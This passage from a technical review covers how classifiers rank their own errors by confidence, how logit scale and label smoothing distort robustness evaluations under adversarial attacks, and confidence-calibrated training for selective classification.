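Two more recent studies also found that softmax confidence ranks errors better than the maximum logit and energy do. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compared all five scores on unaltered images, using four convolutional architectures on each of four datasets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of shifted images, including corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

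| Score | Unaltered images, 16 networks | Shifted images, ViT-B/16 | Shifted images, ConvNeXt-B | Shifted images, EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.876 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Logit gap | 0.874 | – | – | – |
| Entropy | 0.870 | – | – | – |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |

The 16 networks had pretrained features and a briefly trained last layer. According to the study, this training left the scale of the logits uncalibrated, which partly explains the energy score's weak results. It cannot be the whole explanation, because energy also came last among these scores in the fully trained ImageNet classifiers.

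On average, the logit gap ranked errors almost as well as softmax confidence. Both measure how far the top logit is above the others, whereas the maximum logit doesn't depend on the other logits, and log-sum-exp even rises when one of them does. However, softmax confidence ranks errors badly for some accurate networks.

### Accurate networks that rank errors badly

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for confidence scores that could repair such networks without retraining them. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an accurate ImageNet classifier, but its error rate never fell below 5%, no matter how few of its answers were accepted. Among its most confident answers, accepting fewer even raised the error rate. A vision transformer in the same comparison had a 2% error rate on the 61.9% of images where it was most confident.

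They rescaled AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, which makes classifiers of different accuracy easier to compare. They then tested many scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16, an older and less accurate network, were very different:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax confidence, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
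| Logit gap | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Tuning the temperature more than halved the ranking measure for EfficientNet-V2-XL, so temperature scaling can change the ranking by softmax confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* states that it does not, and found little difference in its own tests.

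The best score for EfficientNet-V2-XL was the maximum logit after normalisation. This method subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit and divides by a measure of their overall size:

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k-\bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses the power $p$ using a small set of labelled images, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest logits. Fewer than 500 images were enough for near-optimal results on ImageNet. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate, abstaining on the rest.

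Simple adjustments of this kind noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping softmax confidence for the other 26, including VGG16. When each classifier used whichever score worked better for it, the more accurate classifiers were almost always better at selective classification too.

The improvement persisted on corrupted images, even though the researchers tuned $p$ only on ordinary ones. Moderate corruption reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.8% to 58.9%. The network could regain 80.8% accuracy by declining to answer the images it was least confident about. It could then answer 52.3% of the corrupted images using softmax confidence and 58.6% using the normalised score.

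Networks with very high confidence tended to rank their errors better, so over-confidence was not the cause of poor ranking. Networks that spread probability more evenly gained most from the repair. Cattelan and Silva suspected that poor ranking came from training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing.

### How label smoothing damages the ranking

Label smoothing is common because it often improves accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated its effect by training networks from scratch and varying only the amount of smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel in street scenes.

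Smoothing made the ranking worse in every case, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. With the error rate capped at 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could give an answer for almost none of the images. In one street scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

The explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. Let $\alpha$ be the amount of smoothing, $K$ the number of classes and $e$ the probability that the predicted class is wrong for a given image. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds

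$$\alpha\left(1-e-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted class's logit. Gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a positive value pushes it down.

With 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.1$, smoothing's extra downward push on the logit is 0.0999 if the prediction is certainly right and 0.0499 if it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Smoothing therefore holds down the logits of correct predictions more than those of likely errors. If the network fitted the smoothed labels perfectly, smoothing would not change the order of its confidences. Smoothing makes the ranking worse because the network fits some images better than others, and its confidence on a poorly fitted image can stay too high.

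Xia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained only on photographs with a mix of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. They kept the most confident 10% of each network's answers, or 9,088 images. The network trained without label smoothing made 168 errors among these answers, compared with 470 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 905 for $\alpha=0.3$. Most of the additional errors were on sketches, so smoothing had made the network relatively over-confident about unfamiliar images.

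In the network trained with label smoothing, wrong answers tended to have a larger maximum logit than right answers with the same softmax confidence. The ordinary network had no clear difference between the two.

Logit normalisation makes use of this pattern. Suppose that a network with 1,000 classes produces two outputs:

- In output A, the top logit is 12, the runner-up is 10 and the other 998 logits are 0.
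- In output B, the top logit is 8.86 and all the others are 0.

Both have a softmax confidence of 88%. In A, most of the remaining 12% goes to one class, while in B it is spread across many classes, all far below the top one. With $p=5$, the normalised score is 0.93 for A and 1.00 for B. Label smoothing trains a network to produce outputs like B, so an output like A may mean that the network has not fitted the image well.

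Xia and colleagues give a more general argument, proving that adding a positive constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised maximum without changing the softmax probabilities. The method in use subtracts the average logit, which removes any such constant, so this proof cannot fully explain it. Cattelan and Silva point out that the resulting score can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. The useful information must therefore come from how the network divides probability among the classes it did not predict, as in A and B, rather than from an overall logit level that softmax discards.

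Normalisation greatly improved the ranking in the smoothed networks and did little for the others.

### What one confidence number leaves out

All of these scores use only the logits. Shin and Kim argue that softmax confidence misses information in the layer before them. In the ViT-B/16 transformer, that layer describes an image with 768 numbers, called features. The last layer turns the features $\phi$ into logits, and softmax reduces the logits to a single confidence $c$. A small change $\delta$ in the features changes the confidence by approximately

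$$\nabla_\phi c\cdot\delta$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient, this product is zero. The gradient is a single direction, so changes in the other 767 dimensions don't affect the confidence to first order. Two images can therefore have almost the same confidence even if only one has features typical of its predicted class.

The figure of 767 is a poor measure of how much useful information is missing. The gradient's direction varies between images, so a change that doesn't affect confidence for one image may affect it for another. Larger changes can also have effects that the first-order approximation ignores. Most importantly, any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number would give the same figure, even if it detected errors perfectly. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the argument is local and shows only where extra information could be found. Experiments are needed to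 determine whether it exists there.

One study compared many ways of measuring how unusual an image's features are. Measuring this relative to the predicted class rather than the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the feature score was used alone. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the score was combined with softmax confidence. The feature score mostly measured how well the classes were separated, which the confidence already reflected.

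Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring distance:

1. It collects the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly and finds their 512 main directions of variation.
2. It subtracts the part of each image's features that lies along those directions. In ViT-B/16, this leaves a remainder with 256 dimensions.
3. It measures the distance from a new image's remainder to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
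4. It converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. High percentiles indicate a typical image and a confident answer.

The combined score is

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

where $w$ is the weight given to confidence. The researchers chose $w$ on ordinary validation images and kept it fixed for the altered ones. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so confidence provided most of the signal in both.

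Across five networks and 77 sets of shifted images, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons by AURC adjusted for accuracy. It did so in 379 by AUROC, with a largest drop of 0.0002. But many of the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. One of the larger improvements was on artistic renditions, where the Swin-B transformer went from 0.8197 to 0.8388.

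CANARY generally helped most when the original confidence ranked errors poorly. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on clean images. CANARY raised their average AUROC on shifted images by 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points respectively. This supports the claim that the gain depends on the quality of the original ranking, not just on the architecture.

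Adding a feature distance can make error ranking worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured each image's distance from the average features of its predicted class, using all 512 dimensions. On ordinary test images, confidence and entropy together had an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance reduced it to 0.881, and the distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822.

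The experiment used a single network and training run, but its result is consistent with the finding that ordinary class distances add little to confidence. It also shows that how the scores are combined matters. Gogulapati fitted the combination on 1,000 images, only 76 of which were errors, and the fitting procedure optimised predicted probabilities rather than the ranking. CANARY has only one weight to tune and can stay close to softmax confidence when the distance is uninformative.

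CANARY cannot detect an error if the image's features look typical of the wrong class. On CIFAR-100, another feature-based score had a higher average AUROC than CANARY on both networks tested, but that score often did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet.

### Does the answer survive small changes?

Another way to look for information beyond confidence is to alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, extra brightness, extra contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score is

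$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and $D$ is the average change in confidence.

On unaltered images, consistency was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of models. For the 16 convolutional networks, consistency had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of changes that left the answer the same was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit gap.

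The logit gap explains why. For a rival class to overtake the winner, the fall in the winner's logit and the rise in the rival's must together be at least as large as the gap $g$. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in all the logits, this requires

$$g \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A gap of 10, for example, can close only if this length is at least 7.1. The original output already contains the gap, so consistency can add information only if right and wrong answers with the same logits respond differently to the changes.

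Within groups of unaltered images that had similar logit gaps, the size of the logit changes hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.515. The answers that flipped mostly had small gaps and could already be identified as risky from the gap alone.

Consistency became useful when noise had distorted the original logits. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Blurring was the most useful change, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterward probably depended on that noise. Across 19 types of corruption, consistency added most where the model was most over-confident.

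This is harder to use when the type of corruption is unknown. On blurred images, consistency was worse than the gap by about 0.04. A model trained to combine consistency with confidence improved AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002 when it was trained on other families of corruption, but by 0.067 when its training data included other kinds of noise. The combination therefore needed labelled examples of similar corruption. Consistency also helped to detect PGD attacks, although an attacker who knew about the test could evade it.

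Averaging the predictions on altered images worked better for ranking errors than measuring how much they disagreed. For 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, versus 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence. This is likely because averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, while disagreement mostly repeats information already in the gap.

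A stable answer can still be wrong. On retinal scans, a ResNet-18 kept the same answer after 91% of the changes but was right on 63% of the images. It recognised 12% of the scans with drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. These scans made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images, and the network rarely predicted drusen. Correcting the logits for the difference in class frequencies raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged across all the networks tested on these scans.

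## Why small logits do not prove robustness

Robust models tend to have small logits, but a model with small logits need not be robust. In the opening example, where both kinds of model mistook a frog for a deer, the standard model's top two logits were 14 and 4, and the robust model's were 1.3 and 1.2. Dividing all the standard model's logits by 100 gives 0.14 and 0.04, a gap of 0.1, the same as the robust model's. The rescaled model still misclassifies the frog and every other image it misclassified before.

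Dividing the logits by 100 also divides the margin $m$ and the largest drop in it that an attack can cause, $D$, by 100. With two classes, $m = 10$ and $D = 25$, an attack can put the wrong class ahead by 15, which gives it a confidence of 99.99997%. After rescaling, $m$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 0.25, so the wrong class leads by 0.15 and its confidence is only 53.7%. The attack still works, because its success depends only on the ratio of $D$ to $m$, which is 2.5 in both cases.

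Rescaling a model's logits can change how robust it appears. Most attacks use the loss to guide their search for a harmful change to the input, and the loss depends on the scale of the logits. At an extreme scale, the search may fail even though adversarial examples exist.

### How scale can disable an attack

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient as

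$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so small values alone don't stop it. But if an entry is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its sign is also zero and PGD doesn't change that pixel. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

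Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits can make a network look more robust than it is. They tested a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, trained by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The network appeared to be 79.1% accurate under a cross-entropy attack, barely below its 81.3% on clean images. When they rescaled the logits before each step of the attack, its accuracy fell to 40.1%.

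Very small logits cause a different problem. If ten classes all have probabilities near 10%, the formula gives the nine wrong classes nearly equal weight. The attack then raises their average logit relative to the true class, instead of focusing on the wrong class with the highest logit, which is usually the easiest to raise above the true class. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) also suggests that the loss changes too little between steps to guide the attack.

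Yu and colleagues calculated the scale at which rounding does the least harm. They rescale the logits so that the gap between the top two equals a chosen number $t$. Before the attack succeeds, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to $t(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the confidence after rescaling. With two classes, this equals

$$\frac{t}{1+e^t}$$

which is largest at a gap of about 1.28, or a confidence of 78%. At a gap of 20, it is almost seven million times smaller. The theory assumes that the rounding error has the same maximum size at every scale. This is reasonable for large logits, where the error comes from subtracting a number close to 1. It probably exaggerates the harm from rounding at small scales, because computers store small numbers with about the same relative precision as large ones.

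Some defences need the opposite correction, which is to enlarge the logits during the attack. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training*, or GAIRAT, weights training images by how close they are to the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that multiplying the logits by 10 before softmax made PGD noticeably more successful against it. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried factors from 0.1 to 100 and likewise found that GAIRAT's measured accuracy tended to fall as the factor rose. But rescaling did not make PGD the strongest attack on the 2022 paper's own defence, which did worse against an ensemble of attacks than against PGD at any of these scales.

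### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

Before these problems were widely understood, several researchers tried to make models robust by shrinking their logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three additions to the training loss:

- Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version.
- Clean logit pairing does the same for two randomly chosen unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes.
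- Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.

Clean pairing began as a control experiment, and its apparent success surprised the researchers. They guessed that it worked by making the logits smaller, which led them to try squeezing. On handwritten digits, squeezing combined with random noise on the training images gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, which requires far more computation. On ImageNet, adversarial pairing gave 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training, but the attacks used at most ten steps.

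In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the target class for 98.6% of the images. The loss around each image was bumpier than in a standard network, so the attack needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom's team that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. The attack therefore shows that the public model is not robust, but the original figure remains unverified.

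Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their own networks with each method and compared a default PGD attack with a much stronger one, which used larger steps, more of them, and many random starting points (10,000 for each digit image and 100 for each CIFAR-10 image).

| Training method | Digits, default attack | Digits, strong attack | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strong attack |
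|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

Squeezing looked considerably better than adversarial training under the default CIFAR-10 attack, but worse under the strong attack. All the CIFAR-10 figures are low, partly because the budget was 16 brightness levels, twice the usual.

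Adversarial pairing was more robust, probably because its training includes attacked images, but its benefit over adversarial training was small and inconsistent. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 0.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points.

A network could satisfy the squeezing penalty by shrinking the weights of its last layer, which would leave the same images vulnerable. Mosbach and colleagues also found that squeezing and pairing distorted the loss around an image, creating many local peaks where an attack could get stuck, so scale alone does not explain these failures. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

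Shafahi and colleagues later revived the idea with stronger squeezing and more noise. Their best CIFAR-10 networks had about 50% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with about 47% for an adversarially trained network, and were also more accurate on clean images. The researchers checked for masking in several ways. Nine random restarts made little difference, and unlimited changes to the image reduced accuracy to zero, as expected without masking. But with 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 40.9%, which the researchers concede is worse than adversarial training.

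These networks may well have some real robustness, since Mosbach and colleagues did not test them and used a larger attack budget, but small logits are unlikely to be the cause. Without noise, digit networks trained with squeezing or label smoothing had 0% accuracy under PGD. Smoothing narrowed the gradient gap, but the logit gap collapsed too, so there was no net benefit, much as in the rescaling example. Combining squeezing with noise shrank the gradient gap but increased the logit gap.

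Label smoothing has a similar history as a defence. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that it helps by squeezing the logits and reducing the gradient gap. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it defeated most gradient-based attacks but did not provide stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined label smoothing with adversarial training on a one-step attack, deliberately building a defence that masks gradients to show how such robustness can mislead. Label smoothing also harms error ranking, which is a separate problem from inflated robustness.

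### Temperature and text classifiers

The clearest demonstration that scale can create false robustness comes from text. Attacks on text replace words or characters and look for replacements that lower the model's probability for the right answer. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They then changed only its temperature, so its answer to any given review, and its 89.0% accuracy on unaltered reviews, stayed the same. Its measured accuracy under four attacks nevertheless changed:

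| Attack | Original model | Logits scaled up | Logits scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 21.0% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 25.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.2% |

The largest gains came from making the logits larger, not smaller. Very small and very large logits can both hide a model's weaknesses, but very large logits, which make the model nearly certain of its predictions, hid them much better here.

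Rounding probably explains most of the difference. With two classes, changing the temperature does not change which of two altered reviews has the lower probability for the correct class. With unlimited precision, an attack that only compared these probabilities would therefore make the same choices at any temperature. In practice, many reviews can round to the same probability, so comparing them does not show which change helped. The scaled-down model's average confidence on clean reviews was 50.00007%, and 32-bit arithmetic has only about a dozen distinct values between 50% and that figure.

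An attacker can undo the rescaling. Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that calibrated the model on labelled reviews, ran the attacks on this recalibrated copy, and gave the resulting texts to the original model. For the scaled-up model, accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.8%, and accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 65.6% to 21.6%. Calibration did not work for the scaled-down model, whose accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 21.9%. The researchers had to search directly for the temperature that made an attack most successful, which also lowered that accuracy to 17.8%.

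A training method can produce the same illusion by accident. One form of adversarial training normalises the gradients during training, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack appeared to be 56.5%, but was 18.4% after recalibration.

Raina and colleagues also tested models trained against attacks on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. This training did not reduce confidence as adversarial training does for images. On texts altered by PWWS, average confidence was 87% after training with PGD on the embeddings, compared with 86% for the standard model. Accuracy under PWWS rose only from 20.4% to 26.7%, so these models were far less robust than adversarially trained image models often are. Changes to embeddings may not resemble the word substitutions that real attacks make.

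Training at a high temperature improved robustness more, even though it pushes the logits further apart. At a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured after recalibration, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by one percentage point. Larger logits alone cannot have produced this improvement, for the same reason that smaller ones cannot. The training must have changed how the model responds to altered text relative to its margins.

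### Attack losses that ignore scale

Instead of finding a good temperature for each model, an attacker can use a loss that does not depend on scale. The Carlini–Wagner loss is a partial solution. It uses the margin directly, which avoids the vanishing softmax probabilities, but rescaling the logits still rescales its gradient. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

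Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 14 and the next two have 4 and 2, the loss is $-10/12$, or $-0.83$. Dividing all the logits by 100 gives $-0.10/0.12$, which is the same loss. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second would make the loss exactly $-1$ for every correct answer, so the gradient would be zero. The formula needs at least three classes, so it would not work for the film reviews.

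Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a version of the DLR loss that targets chosen wrong classes. The third attack is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth is the Square attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

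Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published defences without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The cross-entropy attack was particularly unreliable. In the worst case, it left a model with 89.5% accuracy, whereas the DLR attack reduced the same model's accuracy to zero. The DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack in the ensemble.

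### Logits and robustness in 19 models

Schwinn and colleagues examined the logits of 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to be robust. Four had unusual logits or confidence. Jin and Rinard's model and Pang and colleagues' model had logits close to zero, and their confidence was always below 51%. Mustafa and colleagues' model had very large logits. This model and Ding and colleagues' model had an average confidence of about 95%, compared with 67% for the more typical models.

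Standard cross-entropy attacks also overestimated the robust accuracy of these four models by more than 7 percentage points relative to stronger attacks, a larger error than for any of the other 15 models. Schwinn and colleagues therefore designed a new attack loss, Jitter, which rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds random noise so that the attack explores more of the wrong classes.

| Model | Logits or confidence | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, Jitter | Accuracy, longer Jitter attack |
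|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | Logits near zero | 52.3% | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Pang and colleagues | Logits near zero | 61.6% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Very large logits | 19.1% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | High confidence | 50.1% | 47.9% | 43.6% |

Under the longest attack, two models with logits near zero had accuracies of 1% and 54%, while the two very confident models had accuracies of 0% and 44%. In this small group, neither small logits nor low confidence indicates which models are robust.

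Rescaling the logits alone reduced the Jin and Rinard model's accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from the scale of the logits. Adding noise lowered accuracy further, to 7.5%, so something besides scale had also obstructed the attack.

### What a sound evaluation requires

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and Yu and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard. An attack with a single well-scaled loss can come close to it. On one CIFAR-10 model, the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 65.95% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87% in at least 4,900. But on a model trained to maximise its margins, the same loss reduced accuracy only to 47.1%, compared with 39.8% for AutoAttack. Correcting the scale therefore does not replace testing with a varied set of attacks.

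Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation of text classifiers include temperature scaling, with at least a simple recalibration before the attack. Searching for the most damaging temperature is slower but finds cases that calibration misses. Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying many step sizes and random restarts, since the default settings made logit squeezing look effective.

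Even a thorough attack gives only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under the worst allowed change, because a better attack might find more errors. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the answer. Such proofs exist for some models, but in 2018 Mosbach and colleagues noted that the methods for producing them did not yet scale to datasets as large as ImageNet.

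## Rejecting low-confidence answers, and attacks on the confidence itself

Even a robust model gets many attacked images wrong, so a user may prefer no answer to a doubtful one. Selective classification lets the model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Some training methods are designed to keep the model's confidence below that threshold when an attack causes a wrong answer, but an attacker who knows the rule can try to control the confidence as well as the answer.

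### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if confidence tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The model's accuracy limits the coverage it can reach at a given risk. For example, a model that is right on 55% of inputs can answer at most 58% of them at a risk of 5%, even if it ranks them perfectly, because $0.55/0.58$ is about 0.95.

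AURC averages this risk over all levels of coverage, while AUGRC averages a "generalised" risk, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. As with AURC, a lower AUGRC is better. The two can differ a lot when a model makes a very confident mistake. Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and we rank them from most to least confident:

| Ranks of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
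|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

An error in first place doubles AURC, because the risk is 100% when the model accepts only its most confident answer. AUGRC doesn't change. For a large test set and an accuracy of $a$, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

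The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. The second is the penalty for the errors themselves, which remains even if the ranking is perfect.

Sournac and colleagues prefer AUGRC because rare high-confidence errors affect it less. That makes it steadier for comparing training methods, but those errors are the ones that get past a strict threshold. Coverage at a fixed low risk shows them more clearly.

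### Training a model to be unsure when attacked

Ordinary adversarial training asks a network to give the true label full probability on every attacked training image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspected that this is why robustness often fails to carry over to larger or different changes. High confidence in one class cannot sensibly extend to every image further away, whereas uncertainty can. Their method, CCAT, therefore trains the network to become unsure as an image moves away from a training example:

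1. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels.
2. For each image in the other half, the trainer looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class. PGD normally lowers the true class's probability instead, but an attacked image passes the threshold only if a single wrong class has a high probability.
3. The trainer computes a weight that shrinks as the change grows, with $\rho=10$:

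$$\lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

4. The target gives the true class a probability of $\lambda$ and spreads the remaining $1-\lambda$ evenly over all $K$ classes, including the true one.
5. The network learns these targets with the usual cross-entropy loss.

With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 100% on an unaltered image, 41% after a change that uses a tenth of the budget, and 10.1% at half the budget. The network is therefore trained to go from near-certain to nearly uniform predictions well within the budget. Stutz and colleagues expected its predictions to stay nearly uniform beyond the budget too.

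Each model had a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of its right answers on unaltered images. On photographs of house numbers, this threshold was about 0.6 for CCAT. An image counted as an error if any attack produced a wrong answer that passed the threshold. The table compares CCAT with a model that could also reject answers, but was adversarially trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Both models were trained only on changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

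| Attack on house-number images | Adversarial training, error | CCAT, error |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit per pixel as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| Larger limit per pixel | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| Limited overall length of the change | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Limited sum of all pixel changes | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| Limited number of changed pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% |

CCAT's advantage was largest on attacks that neither network had trained on. On the attack used in training, it had higher error than adversarial training on both handwritten digits (7.4% against 1.7%) and CIFAR-10 (68.4% against 62.7%). Doubling the allowed change per pixel raised CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 to 92.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was close to that of ordinary training.

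CCAT also rejected every image that an attack had produced by optimising random noise for high confidence. A network trained only on attacked CIFAR-10 images accepted 72.5% of these noise-based images.

A better attack might raise these error rates, which is a bigger concern for CCAT than for adversarial training. On CCAT's house-number network, the most successful single attack reached an error rate of 23.6%, while seven kinds of attack with 84 restarts in total reached 39.1%. On the adversarially trained network, a single attack reached 52.1%, close to the 56.0% for all attacks combined. CCAT may be harder to fool, or its loss may be harder for attacks to optimize, as logit squeezing's was.

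The measure also counts a rejected attack as a success for the defender. This is reasonable if a person can take over when the model abstains. But CCAT is designed to lower confidence on altered images, so an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering may easily succeed.

### Estimating the true class's probability

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, proposed a method called rectified rejection, which starts from the probability $p_y$ that the model gives the true class. Among answers with more than 50% confidence, $p_y$ would separate right from wrong perfectly, because it is above 50% for every right answer and below 50% for every wrong one.

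The true class is unknown when the model is in use, so a second output, $A(x)$, is trained to estimate the ratio $p_y/p_{\max}$. This ratio is 1 for a right answer and below 1 for a wrong one. Multiplying the estimate by the ordinary confidence gives the rectified confidence, $R(x)=p_{\max}A(x)$.

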